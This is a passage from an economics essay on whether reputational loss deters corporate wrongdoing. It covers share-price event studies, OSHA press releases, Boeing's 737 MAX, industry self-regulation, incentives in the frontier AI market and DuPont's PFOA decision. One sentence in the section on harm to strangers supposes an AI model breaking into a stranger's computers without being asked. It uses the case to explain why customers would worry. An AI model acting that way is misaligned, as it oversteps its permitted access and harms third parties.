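Armour and colleagues started with 341 enforcement announcements, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 28 because the news had leaked, seven because the announcement left out the amount of compensation the company would pay, and eight because the company had changed owners or had other important news at the same time. In 26 of the remaining 40 cases, the company had wronged its customers or investors. For instance, in December 2002 the FSA fined Abbey Life, a subsidiary of Lloyds, £1 million for mis-selling mortgage policies, and the company also had to pay £140 million in compensation.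 In the other 14, the company had harmed strangers. The Royal Bank of Scotland, for example, paid £750,000 in the same month for breaking rules against money laundering.

The event study covered the three days around each announcement. The figures below are averages, as percentages of the company's market value.

| Who was harmed | Cases | Abnormal return | Fine | Compensation | Change left after subtracting both payments |
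|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −2.31 |
| Strangers | 14 | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0 | +0.43 |
| Either group | 40 | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.41 |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the average fine, and about five times the average legal cost if compensation is included. But the whole loss came from cases in which companies had wronged their customers or investors. When the victims were strangers, share prices rose very slightly, but the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

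In a draft revised in 2011, Armour and colleagues described the effect of harming strangers on a company's share price as, if anything, weakly positive. The published article treats the effect as zero, but suggests that a small rise might occur because investors who know that a company has done something wrong may be relieved to hear that it did not cheat its customers.

The 2.31% loss could instead reflect the income companies lost when they had to stop mis-selling, which would lower their value even if every customer stayed. To test this, Armour and colleagues compared misconduct that clearly raised profits with misconduct that did not, such as failing to protect customers' data. The losses were about the same, which suggests they came from customers and investors trusting the company less. The size of the fine did not predict the reputational loss.

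The finding about strangers rests on only 14 cases, which vary so much that the true average could plausibly be between a fall of about 2% and a rise of about 2.5%. The evidence that companies lost less for harming strangers than for harming customers is firmer, because that difference was statistically significant. Armour and colleagues also put back, in stages, the cases they had dropped. With 80 cases, the average fall after wrongs against customers and investors shrank to 1.32%, but the average change after wrongs against strangers stayed close to zero.

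A more serious limitation is the kind of harm involved. Seven of the 14 cases were failures to report share transactions properly, for which the FSA fined HSBC and UBS £100,000 each. They hurt no identifiable person, so customers unsurprisingly did nothing. The cases cannot show how customers would react if a bank's carelessness killed people.

### Why a stranger's injury tells customers little

The usual explanation for this pattern, which does not assume that customers are callous, is that a reputational sanction arises when people revise their expectations of how a company will treat them. Someone who learns that an insurer mis-sold policies has reason to avoid it or demand better terms, but learns almost nothing about whether its policies are good from hearing that it failed to report its share trades.

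A company's harm to strangers is a warning to its customers only if companies that harm strangers are also more likely to cheat customers. Suppose one company in five cheats its customers, and outsiders cannot tell which ones. A regulator then announces that one company has harmed strangers. If companies that cheat customers are no more likely than others to harm strangers, the chance that this company cheats is still 20%, and the announcement gives its customers no selfish reason to leave. If companies that cheat customers harm strangers twice as often as the rest, the chance rises to 33%. Some customers might then leave, but far fewer than if the regulator had caught the company cheating them.

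The link between harming strangers and losing customers could be stronger for an AI developer than for a bank. If a model breaks into a stranger's computers without anyone asking it to, businesses that use the model have reason to worry about their own computers. But if criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the model has done what its user wanted. Other customers learn little about how it will behave for them, and some may take the attack as evidence that the model is capable.

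### Pollution and other harm to the public

Pollution is a better example of serious harm to strangers than faulty paperwork. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied American companies that broke environmental laws. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary, they collected 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, measured abnormal stock returns over the two days around the first press report, and found documented fines for 148 of the violations.

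The polluting companies lost about 1% of their market value on average, a statistically significant drop. But this was similar to what they paid in legal penalties, and companies that faced larger penalties lost more. If investors had expected customers to punish polluters as well, share prices should have fallen by more than the legal cost. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly concluded that environmental violations are punished mainly through the law. In the British sample, by contrast, the reputational loss was several times the legal cost and did not depend on it.

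The comparison holds only on average. An earlier version of the research, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), could explain very little of why one polluter paid more than another. Investors who read the first press report must therefore have been guessing at the fine, and a high guess in one case could hide a real reputational loss. This is less likely across hundreds of cases.

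Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original findings and then applied the method to more recent violations. Share prices fell less than before, and the reputational penalty was still too small on average to distinguish from zero. Greater public concern about the environment had evidently not made investors expect customers to leave.

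One exception is the BP oil spill of 2010, which killed 11 workers and released millions of gallons of oil into the sea. Research cited in Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), a draft study of workplace safety, found that BP's sales volumes and profit margins fell significantly in the following weeks. Most of BP's customers had suffered no harm from the spill, so some were apparently acting on behalf of others. Switching was easy because another petrol station is usually nearby and the fuel is much the same. The spill was also among the most heavily publicized industrial accidents in recent history, and few of the 478 violations can have received comparable attention.

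Jonathan Karpoff, who also worked on the environmental and accounting-fraud studies, surveyed the wider research in 2012. According to de Batz and Kočenda, he found that accounting fraud leads to the largest share-price falls. Product recalls, air crashes and antitrust charges lead to smaller ones, and environmental violations cause little or no significant reaction. They report that investors also do little to punish bribery of foreign officials, which, like environmental violations, mainly harms outsiders.

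But harm to customers does not guarantee a large loss. The individual studies that de Batz and Kočenda cite found that share prices fell by an average of 2.3% over three days after antitrust charges, and 1.7% in one day after air crashes caused by pilot error. After American car recalls the fall was only 0.32% over two days, even though the people at risk were the carmaker's own customers. Recalls are common and usually come with a free repair, so drivers may learn little from them that they didn't expect. All these figures include expected legal costs, so the reputational part is smaller.

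Wehrly, who worked on both environmental studies, explains that the distinction matters for policy because, in the standard economic theory of penalties, a company's expected legal and reputational losses should together equal the harm it causes. Suppose a wrong does £100 million of damage and the company is certain to be exposed. A £10 million fine is enough if the victims are customers and the company will lose £90 million of business, but the fine has to be the full £100 million if the victims are strangers and no customer leaves.

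In a column for the economics site VoxEU, *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, Armour and colleagues argued that penalties should be much larger when the victims are strangers. British regulators had not been doing this. Companies that harmed strangers paid an average of 0.19% of their market value, while those that harmed customers or investors paid 0.31% including compensation. Armour and colleagues thought regulators had begun to recognize the need for larger penalties, because later fines on banks for misconduct in the interest-rate and currency markets were far larger than any in their sample.

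### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The strongest evidence that publicity makes companies safer comes from American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has about 2,000 inspectors for millions of workplaces, so most employers can expect never to see one. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Each release named the company, described the violations and stated the penalties, and OSHA sent it to local newspapers and the industry's trade press. David Michaels, who ran the agency, called this "regulation by shaming".

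Companies with large penalties differ from companies with small ones in other ways, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020), the published version of the study, instead compared companies just above and just below the cutoff. A company fined $41,000 is very similar to one fined $39,000, but it is much more likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA had not told the public about the cutoff, so companies had no reason to negotiate their penalties down to just below it. Regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points, but that was enough for a comparison.

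Johnson then looked at other workplaces in the same industry and within five kilometres, since their managers were the most likely to have seen the news. OSHA can find violations only where it inspects, and a press release might change which workplaces it visits, so he used inspections that OSHA had planned in advance rather than those that followed an accident or a complaint. In the three years after a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at the neighbouring workplaces, and serious accidents also became less common. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%, so reading about a neighbour's penalty apparently had more effect than a visit from an inspector.

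Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. The number is large because an inspection mainly affects one workplace, while a release reaches many. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, a release had weaker effects up to 50 kilometres away. The number also depends heavily on his method. His 2017 draft found the same 73% effect on nearby workplaces but gave a conservative estimate of at least 40 inspections.

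Shame appears to have worked well here, but it protected employees, who deal with the company every day and can resign, refuse dangerous work, demand higher pay or go on strike. Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), published by the American Economic Association, reports improvements only in places where unions were strong, whether or not the particular workplace had a union. If publicity helps even employees only when they are well organized, people with no connection to the company can expect less protection from it.

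In one case, a customer did act on behalf of strangers. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavourings manufacturer a week after an OSHA release described widespread safety violations there, although the injured or endangered workers were not Starbucks' own. But Starbucks is a consumer brand that people could have criticized for keeping such a supplier, and it could probably buy flavourings elsewhere. A less visible buyer might have kept the contract.

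Every release also reported a legal finding. An inspector had visited the workplace, documented violations and imposed a penalty before any journalist heard about it. Unlike Wirecard's investors, readers didn't have to decide whether to believe an anonymous critic or the company. The releases are therefore evidence of what publicity adds to enforcement, but not of what it would achieve where no inspector has the right to enter.

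It is also unclear whether the neighbouring employers feared disgrace or the inspectors, because a press release reminds managers that OSHA exists and imposes large penalties. Johnson considers this possibility in his draft. His result for unions seems to count against it, because a reminder about inspectors should also have affected managers where unions were weak. Michaels said company lawyers had told him that their clients worried more about appearing in a release than about the fine. His account is second-hand, and the clients may have feared that a release would bring more attention from regulators.

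Newer research makes the result for unions harder to interpret. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied 554 OSHA press releases between 2003 and 2023 and more than a million complaints by workers. They compared counties where a penalty led to a press release with counties in the same state where the penalty was below the cutoff for a release. After a release, workers in the same county and industry sent OSHA about 15% more complaints. Complaints rose only if the news media covered the release, and the increase was concentrated in states with strong unions.

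The complaints led to 14% more inspections, which found more violations, and injuries fell over the next two years. Employers near a strong union may have improved because they expected their workers to call an inspector, in which case the union result would be evidence that legal enforcement works. This effect is hard to separate from that of workers confronting employers directly, because workers willing to confront an employer are probably also willing to report it.

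The additional inspections were too few to explain Johnson's result by themselves. Heese and Leonelli estimate that all 554 releases led to 172 extra inspections over six months, or about one for every three releases. Fear of an inspection could still have affected many more employers than were inspected. They also estimate that the releases prevented 144 injuries, about one for every four releases. That is worthwhile because a release costs almost nothing to publish, but the benefit is smaller than a comparison with 210 inspections suggests. The increase in complaints disappeared after about six months, so a regulator that wants this effect has to keep finding violations to publicize.

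For environmental violations, where most victims are strangers, publicity without a penalty seems to have done even less. Johnson's draft cites a study by Shimshack and Ward (2005) of inspections by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Violations fell substantially across the whole state after an inspection that ended in a fine, but inspections that ended without one had no detectable effect on other companies. The comparison is loose because the study looked at inspections rather than press releases, but it fits the evidence from share prices that the threat of a legal penalty is what restrains polluters.

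### Whether the American results hold elsewhere

Most of this research is American, and American markets seem to punish misconduct more heavily than others. De Batz and Kočenda's study of financial crimes covers 32,500 crimes in 17 countries between 1965 and 2018. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish large effects, they estimated an average loss of 0.70% a day in the United States and 0.28% elsewhere, or about 2.8% and 1.1% over a typical four-day window. The exaggeration caused by that tendency was also more than twice as large in the American studies.

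The difference may come from the type of crime studied and the timing of the news rather than from nationality. American researchers often study accounting fraud, which causes much larger losses than other financial crimes in any country. Americans also tend to hear about a case when someone first makes an allegation, which is when share prices react most, while many other countries keep proceedings confidential until the verdict. When de Batz and Kočenda accounted for the type of crime, the stage of the case and other features of each study, being American no longer had a clear effect. They caution that about two-thirds of the studies they used were American, which leaves few others for comparison. A country that wants stronger reputational sanctions might therefore get further by announcing investigations earlier than by waiting for its culture to change, although earlier announcements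 would also harm companies that turn out to be innocent.

Their correction is a reason to doubt the exact size of the British losses. If the 2.62% fall after wrongs against customers and investors were three times too large, the real fall would be about 0.9%. Subtracting fines and compensation would leave a reputational loss of about 0.6%, roughly twice the legal cost. But an average correction is not a reliable guide to a single study, and Armour and colleagues had less freedom to choose cases than most researchers because they started from every enforcement announcement the two bodies had made. The finding that companies lost nothing for harming strangers is less doubtful, since a preference for large losses would tend to hide such a result.

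De Batz and Kočenda cover only financial crimes, so their figures cannot be used to compare how much customers in different countries care about strangers. Fewer than 4% of the studies they collected compared countries. The closest check on the British result is the German study of misconduct between 2010 and 2019, which found the same pattern with a smaller gap.

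## Under which market structures reputation restrains a company

Even customers whom a company has cheated can punish it only under certain market conditions. Klein and Leffler's model assumes that buyers find out what they bought, buy repeatedly and can switch to another seller, and that the company's decision-makers feel the loss when buyers leave. For reputation to make a whole industry safer, a company that takes more care than its rivals must also win business from them. Few markets meet all five conditions.

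### Judging safety and buying again

Airlines should be among the best judges of a product's safety, because they employ engineers and pilots to assess the planes they buy. Yet the Boeing 737 MAX contained software that could push the plane's nose down on the reading of a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Most airlines learned about the software only after a MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. If expert buyers could not see the danger beforehand, ordinary consumers are unlikely to see the dangers in most complicated products.

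To punish a company, customers also need future purchases to withhold. The shoppers who boycotted Namyang Dairy bought milk every week, so they could stop buying immediately and continue for years. An airline orders planes in large batches and may not place its next large order for a decade. Where few buyers return, new buyers can punish the company instead if they hear about the misconduct. Neither group can deter a company close to bankruptcy, because it has few future sales to lose.

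### Boeing and the queue at Airbus

Boeing has one large competitor, Airbus. In 2018 Boeing delivered 806 airliners and Airbus 800. In 2019 Boeing delivered 380 and Airbus 863, so Boeing's share of the two companies' deliveries fell from 50% to 31%. Regulators, rather than reputational damage, caused most of this drop. They grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019, which stopped Boeing from delivering it.

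Orders are a better guide to what airlines wanted. Boeing's cancellations exceeded its new orders by 87 in 2019, and it lost hundreds more orders in 2020, when the pandemic gave airlines another reason to cancel. But the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent for 200 MAX jets in June 2019, three months after the second crash. In 2021, the first full year after US regulators cleared the plane, Boeing took 909 orders before cancellations, compared with 771 for Airbus.

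Airlines had little alternative to Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. At the end of 2019 Airbus had 7,482 undelivered planes on order, more than eight years of production at that year's pace. An airline that cancelled its MAX order and turned to Airbus would have joined the back of the queue, and an airline that flew only 737s would also have had to retrain its pilots and mechanics. Airlines could still use the crashes to bargain for a lower price. Such discounts are also a reputational loss, so order numbers understate what the crashes cost Boeing.

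Rivals' spare capacity therefore limits how much a company can lose from exposure. In the earlier example, exposure cost a company $10 billion because every customer left. If rivals had room for only 15% of those customers, and the company's premium fell in proportion, exposure would cost it $1.5 billion. The company would then cut the corner to save $2 billion, even if it were certain to be caught.

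Airbus has not increased its output much since. Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026) reports that Airbus aims to deliver 870 planes this year, seven more than in 2019, and needs a record December to do it. In the first ten months of 2026, Boeing delivered 524 planes and Airbus 621, which brings Boeing's share of their combined deliveries back to 46%. *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October* (Catchpole, 2026) reports that Boeing had its best October for net orders since 1997, mostly because one leasing company ordered 140 MAX jets. A wing shortage was one of the factors limiting Boeing's deliveries.

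The disgrace also did not make Boeing careful in its factories. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The US aviation regulator responded by capping the number of MAX jets Boeing could build each month, a penalty that did not depend on airlines being able to buy from another manufacturer.

### Who bears the loss and who gains from it

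A company's losses deter its managers only if the managers share them. Families that control South Korean companies can leave most of the cost of a scandal to other shareholders, and salaried managers can keep large benefits even when they are dismissed. Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. He received no severance pay and forfeited some shares, but he kept stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. Losing the job was a real punishment, but a small one compared with the more than $20 billion that the 737 MAX crashes cost the company.

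For reputation to restrain companies, careful ones also have to benefit, as Volvo did. They benefit less where customers judge companies as a group, as American buyers did with German carmakers after Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Each company then bears only part of the reputational damage it causes and receives only part of the benefit of its own care.

### When an industry shares one reputation

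Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) gave the first formal account of how such a shared reputation rises and falls. Its examples are officials in a corrupt country and workers who build a brand of car, but the reasoning also fits companies in an industry. Outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they judge the member partly by what they know of the group. A shared reputation can restrain members only when individual records are partly visible, because outsiders who saw everything would not need it, and if they saw nothing about individuals, no member would have a reason to protect it.

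Tirole's model contains people who are always honest, people who always cheat, and opportunists who do whatever is most profitable. Suppose they make up 50%, 10% and 40% of the suppliers in a trade, and buyers discover half of those who cheat. A buyer can give a supplier an important job or a minor one. Compared with the minor job, the important one earns the buyer an extra $4 if the supplier is honest and costs an extra $10 if the supplier cheats. The buyer should therefore offer it only to a supplier who is more than 71% likely to be honest.

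The same trade can settle into either of two outcomes. If the opportunists behave, 90 suppliers in 100 are honest and 5 of the 10 cheats escape notice, so a supplier with a clean record is 95% likely to be honest. Buyers offer these suppliers important jobs, and opportunists stay honest to keep getting them. If the opportunists cheat, only 50 suppliers in 100 are honest and 25 cheats escape notice. A supplier with a clean record is then only 67% likely to be honest, which is too low for buyers to trust anyone. Opportunists gain nothing extra from honesty, and cheating remains profitable. Tirole (1993), a working paper, describes honesty in this situation as a "low-yield investment".

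A group's outcome depends on its history. In the model, one brief period in which everybody cheats can permanently ruin the group's reputation. Those who cheated have already damaged their records and have less to lose by cheating again, while newcomers are distrusted too, so honesty isn't worthwhile for them. A short crackdown has no lasting effect, because buyers need to see a long run of good behaviour before they trust a clean record again. Tirole cautioned that this was an example and that he had no general proof that trust is easier to lose than to rebuild.

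### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two American industries have tried to protect a shared reputation by policing themselves. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the country's nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they did so because they recognized that the actions of any one utility affected them all. The main study of INPO is Rees's aptly titled *Hostages of Each Other*.

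INPO has no legal power over its members, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) noted, but it can put pressure on them. According to slides published by CSIS, it keeps its reports confidential, takes unresolved problems to the company's board and can press for a change of leadership. Some members challenged it in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. Its ratings also affect how much a plant pays for insurance. INPO's work seems to have helped. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites MIT research linking INPO to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power.

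However, nuclear operators had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. An emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million even when nothing is badly wrong, so a safer plant is often more profitable. Utilities also competed little with one another, so they could share what they learned without helping a rival. The law gave them a financial stake in one another's safety as well. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that this shared liability drove them to create INPO, and that a plant outside it would find insurance nearly impossible to get.

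INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the NRC, which could close a plant. INPO twice passed its assessment to the NRC, which inspected the plants and ordered one to shut. INPO still missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. Lochbaum (2008), a critic of the industry, pointed out that INPO sets stricter standards than the NRC, so a plant that falls below the legal minimum must already have fallen below INPO's. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, wrote in his slides that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient".

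The arrangement may be weakening. Of the nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactors, only one has joined INPO's programme for suppliers, and Camacho reports that others think it is too early or have not committed. A start-up that has never run a reactor has less to lose from a collapse of public trust than a utility that runs ten. The NRC also plans to inspect plants less often, and its chair has justified this by citing the industry's safety culture, which developed under the threat of those inspections.

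Chemical companies tried a similar approach without a regulator to enforce it. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls after the leak found that only Americans living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. The share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to accept.

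The code set no targets for how much pollution a company could release. Members assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check it. The association could expel a company but had not done so, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another. It relied on shame, which it considered its most effective form of pressure. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". At meetings of chief executives, companies that were falling behind had to face the others.

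King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care worked. They used public government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than other companies, and some tests suggested they improved more slowly.

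The finding that members did worse is uncertain, because it disappeared when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies did, and the study did not cover accidents. Still, the study found no evidence that shame among chief executives made their companies cleaner. Pollution fell by nearly half across the industry, and companies outside the code began cutting theirs faster after 1990. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that the progress came mainly from public pressure and greater efficiency.

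Membership may even have protected bad performers. King and Lenox suggest that a common code can act as a smokescreen, since outsiders cannot tell which companies keep a promise that all of them make. In Tirole's terms, the code makes individual records harder to see. The industry later added checks by outsiders, and King now argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, usually with independent verification. Claims Journal (2010) reported that when a presidential commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling after the BP spill, its co-chairman said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

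### The market for frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available AI models. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of the American business customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reached 6.3%, and Kharazian expects it to turn the two-way race for business customers into a three-way one.

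Only 56.8% of the businesses paid any AI company, so at least 28.6% paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. At least half of the businesses that pay for AI therefore already have an account with a rival. They can move much of their work the same day, whereas an airline would have waited years for its planes. They also aren't tied by contract. Kahn (2026) says in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

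Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also give dissatisfied customers an alternative. In early December 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models. But a downloaded model keeps working however badly its maker behaves, and its users have no subscription to cancel.

Customers may find it harder to switch AI providers. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said that Anthropic needs to become so embedded in its customers' businesses that leaving would be almost impossible. That would be good for its shareholders but would remove one of the main ways customers can discipline it.

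For now, Anthropic would feel a loss of customers quickly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%. The company has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. If its costs did not fall, losing 11% of its revenue would wipe out its operating profit. But it could use some of the computers left idle for research, and it had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public, so a boycott would hurt without threatening its survival.

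Revenue is also concentrated. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers, and most of these are technology, finance and technical service companies. The median company in the top 1% of spenders paid $10,200 per employee in October. Buyers spending this much have good reason to study what they buy, and a few dozen of them acting together could get a developer's attention.

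Customers can study how well a model does their work. But suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million tasks. A customer that gives it 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of seeing this, and will probably think the model is safe. Customers have also had good reasons to switch companies that were unrelated to safety. In *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, Kitson (2026) reported in August on Ramp data that showed business shifting between OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to customers who disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's newest one.

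A lab probably would not gain customers by being more careful. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to improve its own AI. If that is right, the market rewards speed more than caution. Kharazian reports that the average price of using a model fell by 21% in a month. Costs are falling too, so profits need not shrink as fast as prices, but a price war threatens the price premium that Klein and Leffler's mechanism depends on.

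Some rivals have a stake in each other's success. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares when the company went public in November. A scandal at Anthropic might bring Google new customers, but it would also reduce the value of Google's investment.

Anthropic's ownership resembles a chaebol's in that control is separated from the right to profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to any profit. Ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing, as quoted in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The founders keep this control until the holding company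 has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price of $88.91 on November 20, so a 10% fall would cost each of them about $2 billion. But Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders together own only about 10% of the company, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. That would leave them with half of the votes but only about 2% of the company's value, close to the 2.7% stake with which the family in the earlier chaebol example controlled a company.

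The comparison has limits. The founders are giving their shares to causes they presumably care about, so they may still mind if the price falls. Their control also lets them accept a loss for the sake of safety that ordinary shareholders would have refused. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, so only conscience or concern for their own reputations could restrain them. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

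Anthropic's S-1 filing lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Frontier labs could come to share a reputation, as nuclear operators do, because one disaster might turn the public against all of them. But they have much less reason than nuclear operators to inspect one another, because no law makes them pay for each other's accidents and they compete for the same customers.

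| Condition | Do frontier labs meet it? | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can judge safety | Mostly not | Customers see how well a model does their work, but rarely its most dangerous behaviour |
| Customers buy again | Yes | Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its spending on computing power is committed |
| Customers can switch | Yes, for now | At least 28.6% of the businesses Ramp tracks pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, and open-weight models are about three months behind |
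| Owners and managers bear the loss | Partly, at Anthropic | The founders control half the votes with about 10% of the company's value, which will fall to about 2% if they keep their pledges |
| Rivals gain by being safer | Little sign of it | Customers have moved for better models, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as refusing to slow down alone |

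## Harms that are spread thin or arrive late

Even if customers can easily leave a company and its owners would bear the whole loss, the punishment may come decades after the decision that caused it, or the harm may exceed everything the company is worth. In either case, the threat of losing customers can be too weak to deter the company, even if that loss is certain.

### Delay and limited assets

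The basic condition for staying safe, that the expected loss of trade exceeds the saving from cutting corners ($pV > S$), treats the loss as immediate. If exposure comes $T$ years later, the company earns its usual income in the meantime and the loss counts for less today:

$$\frac{pV}{(1+r)^T} > S$$

The company in the earlier example would save $2 billion by cutting the corner and lose trade worth $10 billion. It discounts future income at 10% a year.

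| Years until exposure | Value today of the $10 billion loss | Chance of exposure needed to deter the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 20% |
| 5 | $6.2 billion | 32% |
| 10 | $3.9 billion | 52% |
| 15 | $2.4 billion | 84% |
| 20 | $1.5 billion | No chance is high enough |

If exposure is more than about 17 years away, the company cuts the corner even when exposure is certain. If its owners are more patient and use a discount rate of 5%, the same premium of $1 billion a year is worth $20 billion, losing it in 20 years costs $7.5 billion today, and a 27% chance of exposure is enough to deter the company. Reputation can therefore guard against distant harm, but only in a company whose owners are unusually patient and whose managers act for them.

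The second limit is that a company cannot lose more than it owns, which Shavell (1986) called *The Judgment Proof Problem*. If $D$ stands for the damages a court would award and $A$ for everything the company is worth, the condition becomes:

$$\frac{p \times \min(V + D,\ A)}{(1+r)^T} > S$$

A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of harm can lose at most a tenth of that amount. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 1%, and a precaution costing $10 billion would remove the risk. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. But the company's expected loss is at most $5 billion, even if the loss comes immediately, so it does better financially by skipping the precaution. Damage to its reputation cannot raise that maximum, because the company's value already includes the future business it could lose.

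Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million of assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility might spend too little on safety and might also build a plant that nobody should build. An AI developer could similarly test a model too little, or train one that is too dangerous to train at all.

### What DuPont knew and what it chose

Outsiders rarely see how a company weighs a distant harm against a present saving. Lawsuits against the American chemical company DuPont brought out thousands of internal documents, and *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses them to reconstruct one such decision from 1984.

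From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. By the early 1960s the company's chief toxicologist had found that it enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and in 1979 a company laboratory reported that PFOA killed dogs.

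In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, told it about a study in which exposed rats had offspring with eye and nostril defects. DuPont monitored the babies of seven of its workers and found similar defects in two. Seven births is a tiny sample, but DuPont's guidelines treated a rate of 20% as alarming. The company moved women out of the unit and told neither the authorities nor the plant's neighbours.

In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected local tap water and found PFOA in it. The heads of the company's business units met that May to decide what to do. They could stop using PFOA, which they thought would put $100 million to $200 million of yearly profit at risk. They could keep using it and build an incinerator for $1 million, plus $1 million a year in running costs. Or they could carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to carry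 on, and DuPont more than doubled production.

The documents do not show that these executives set out to hurt anyone. The memo of the meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, although the memo left out important evidence. But when company scientists asked in 1991 for money to study PFOA further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

### Whether pollution paid

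Shapira and Zingales put the lifetime cost of the incinerator at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. They deliberately kept their estimate of the harm low, at $369 million, by including only the 70,000 people most exposed and the six diseases that an independent science panel later linked to PFOA. Neighbours therefore bore about $20 of harm for every dollar DuPont saved.

DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and medical monitoring, mostly in 2005 and 2017. Shapira and Zingales discounted these payments to 1984 at 9.8%, the interest rate on short-term US government debt at the time, and got about $100 million. The largest payment, $670 million in 2017, accounts for only about $31 million of that. The incinerator would have cost $18.8 million, so even a manager who foresaw the whole bill would have gained by building it only if the chance of having to pay exceeded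 19%.

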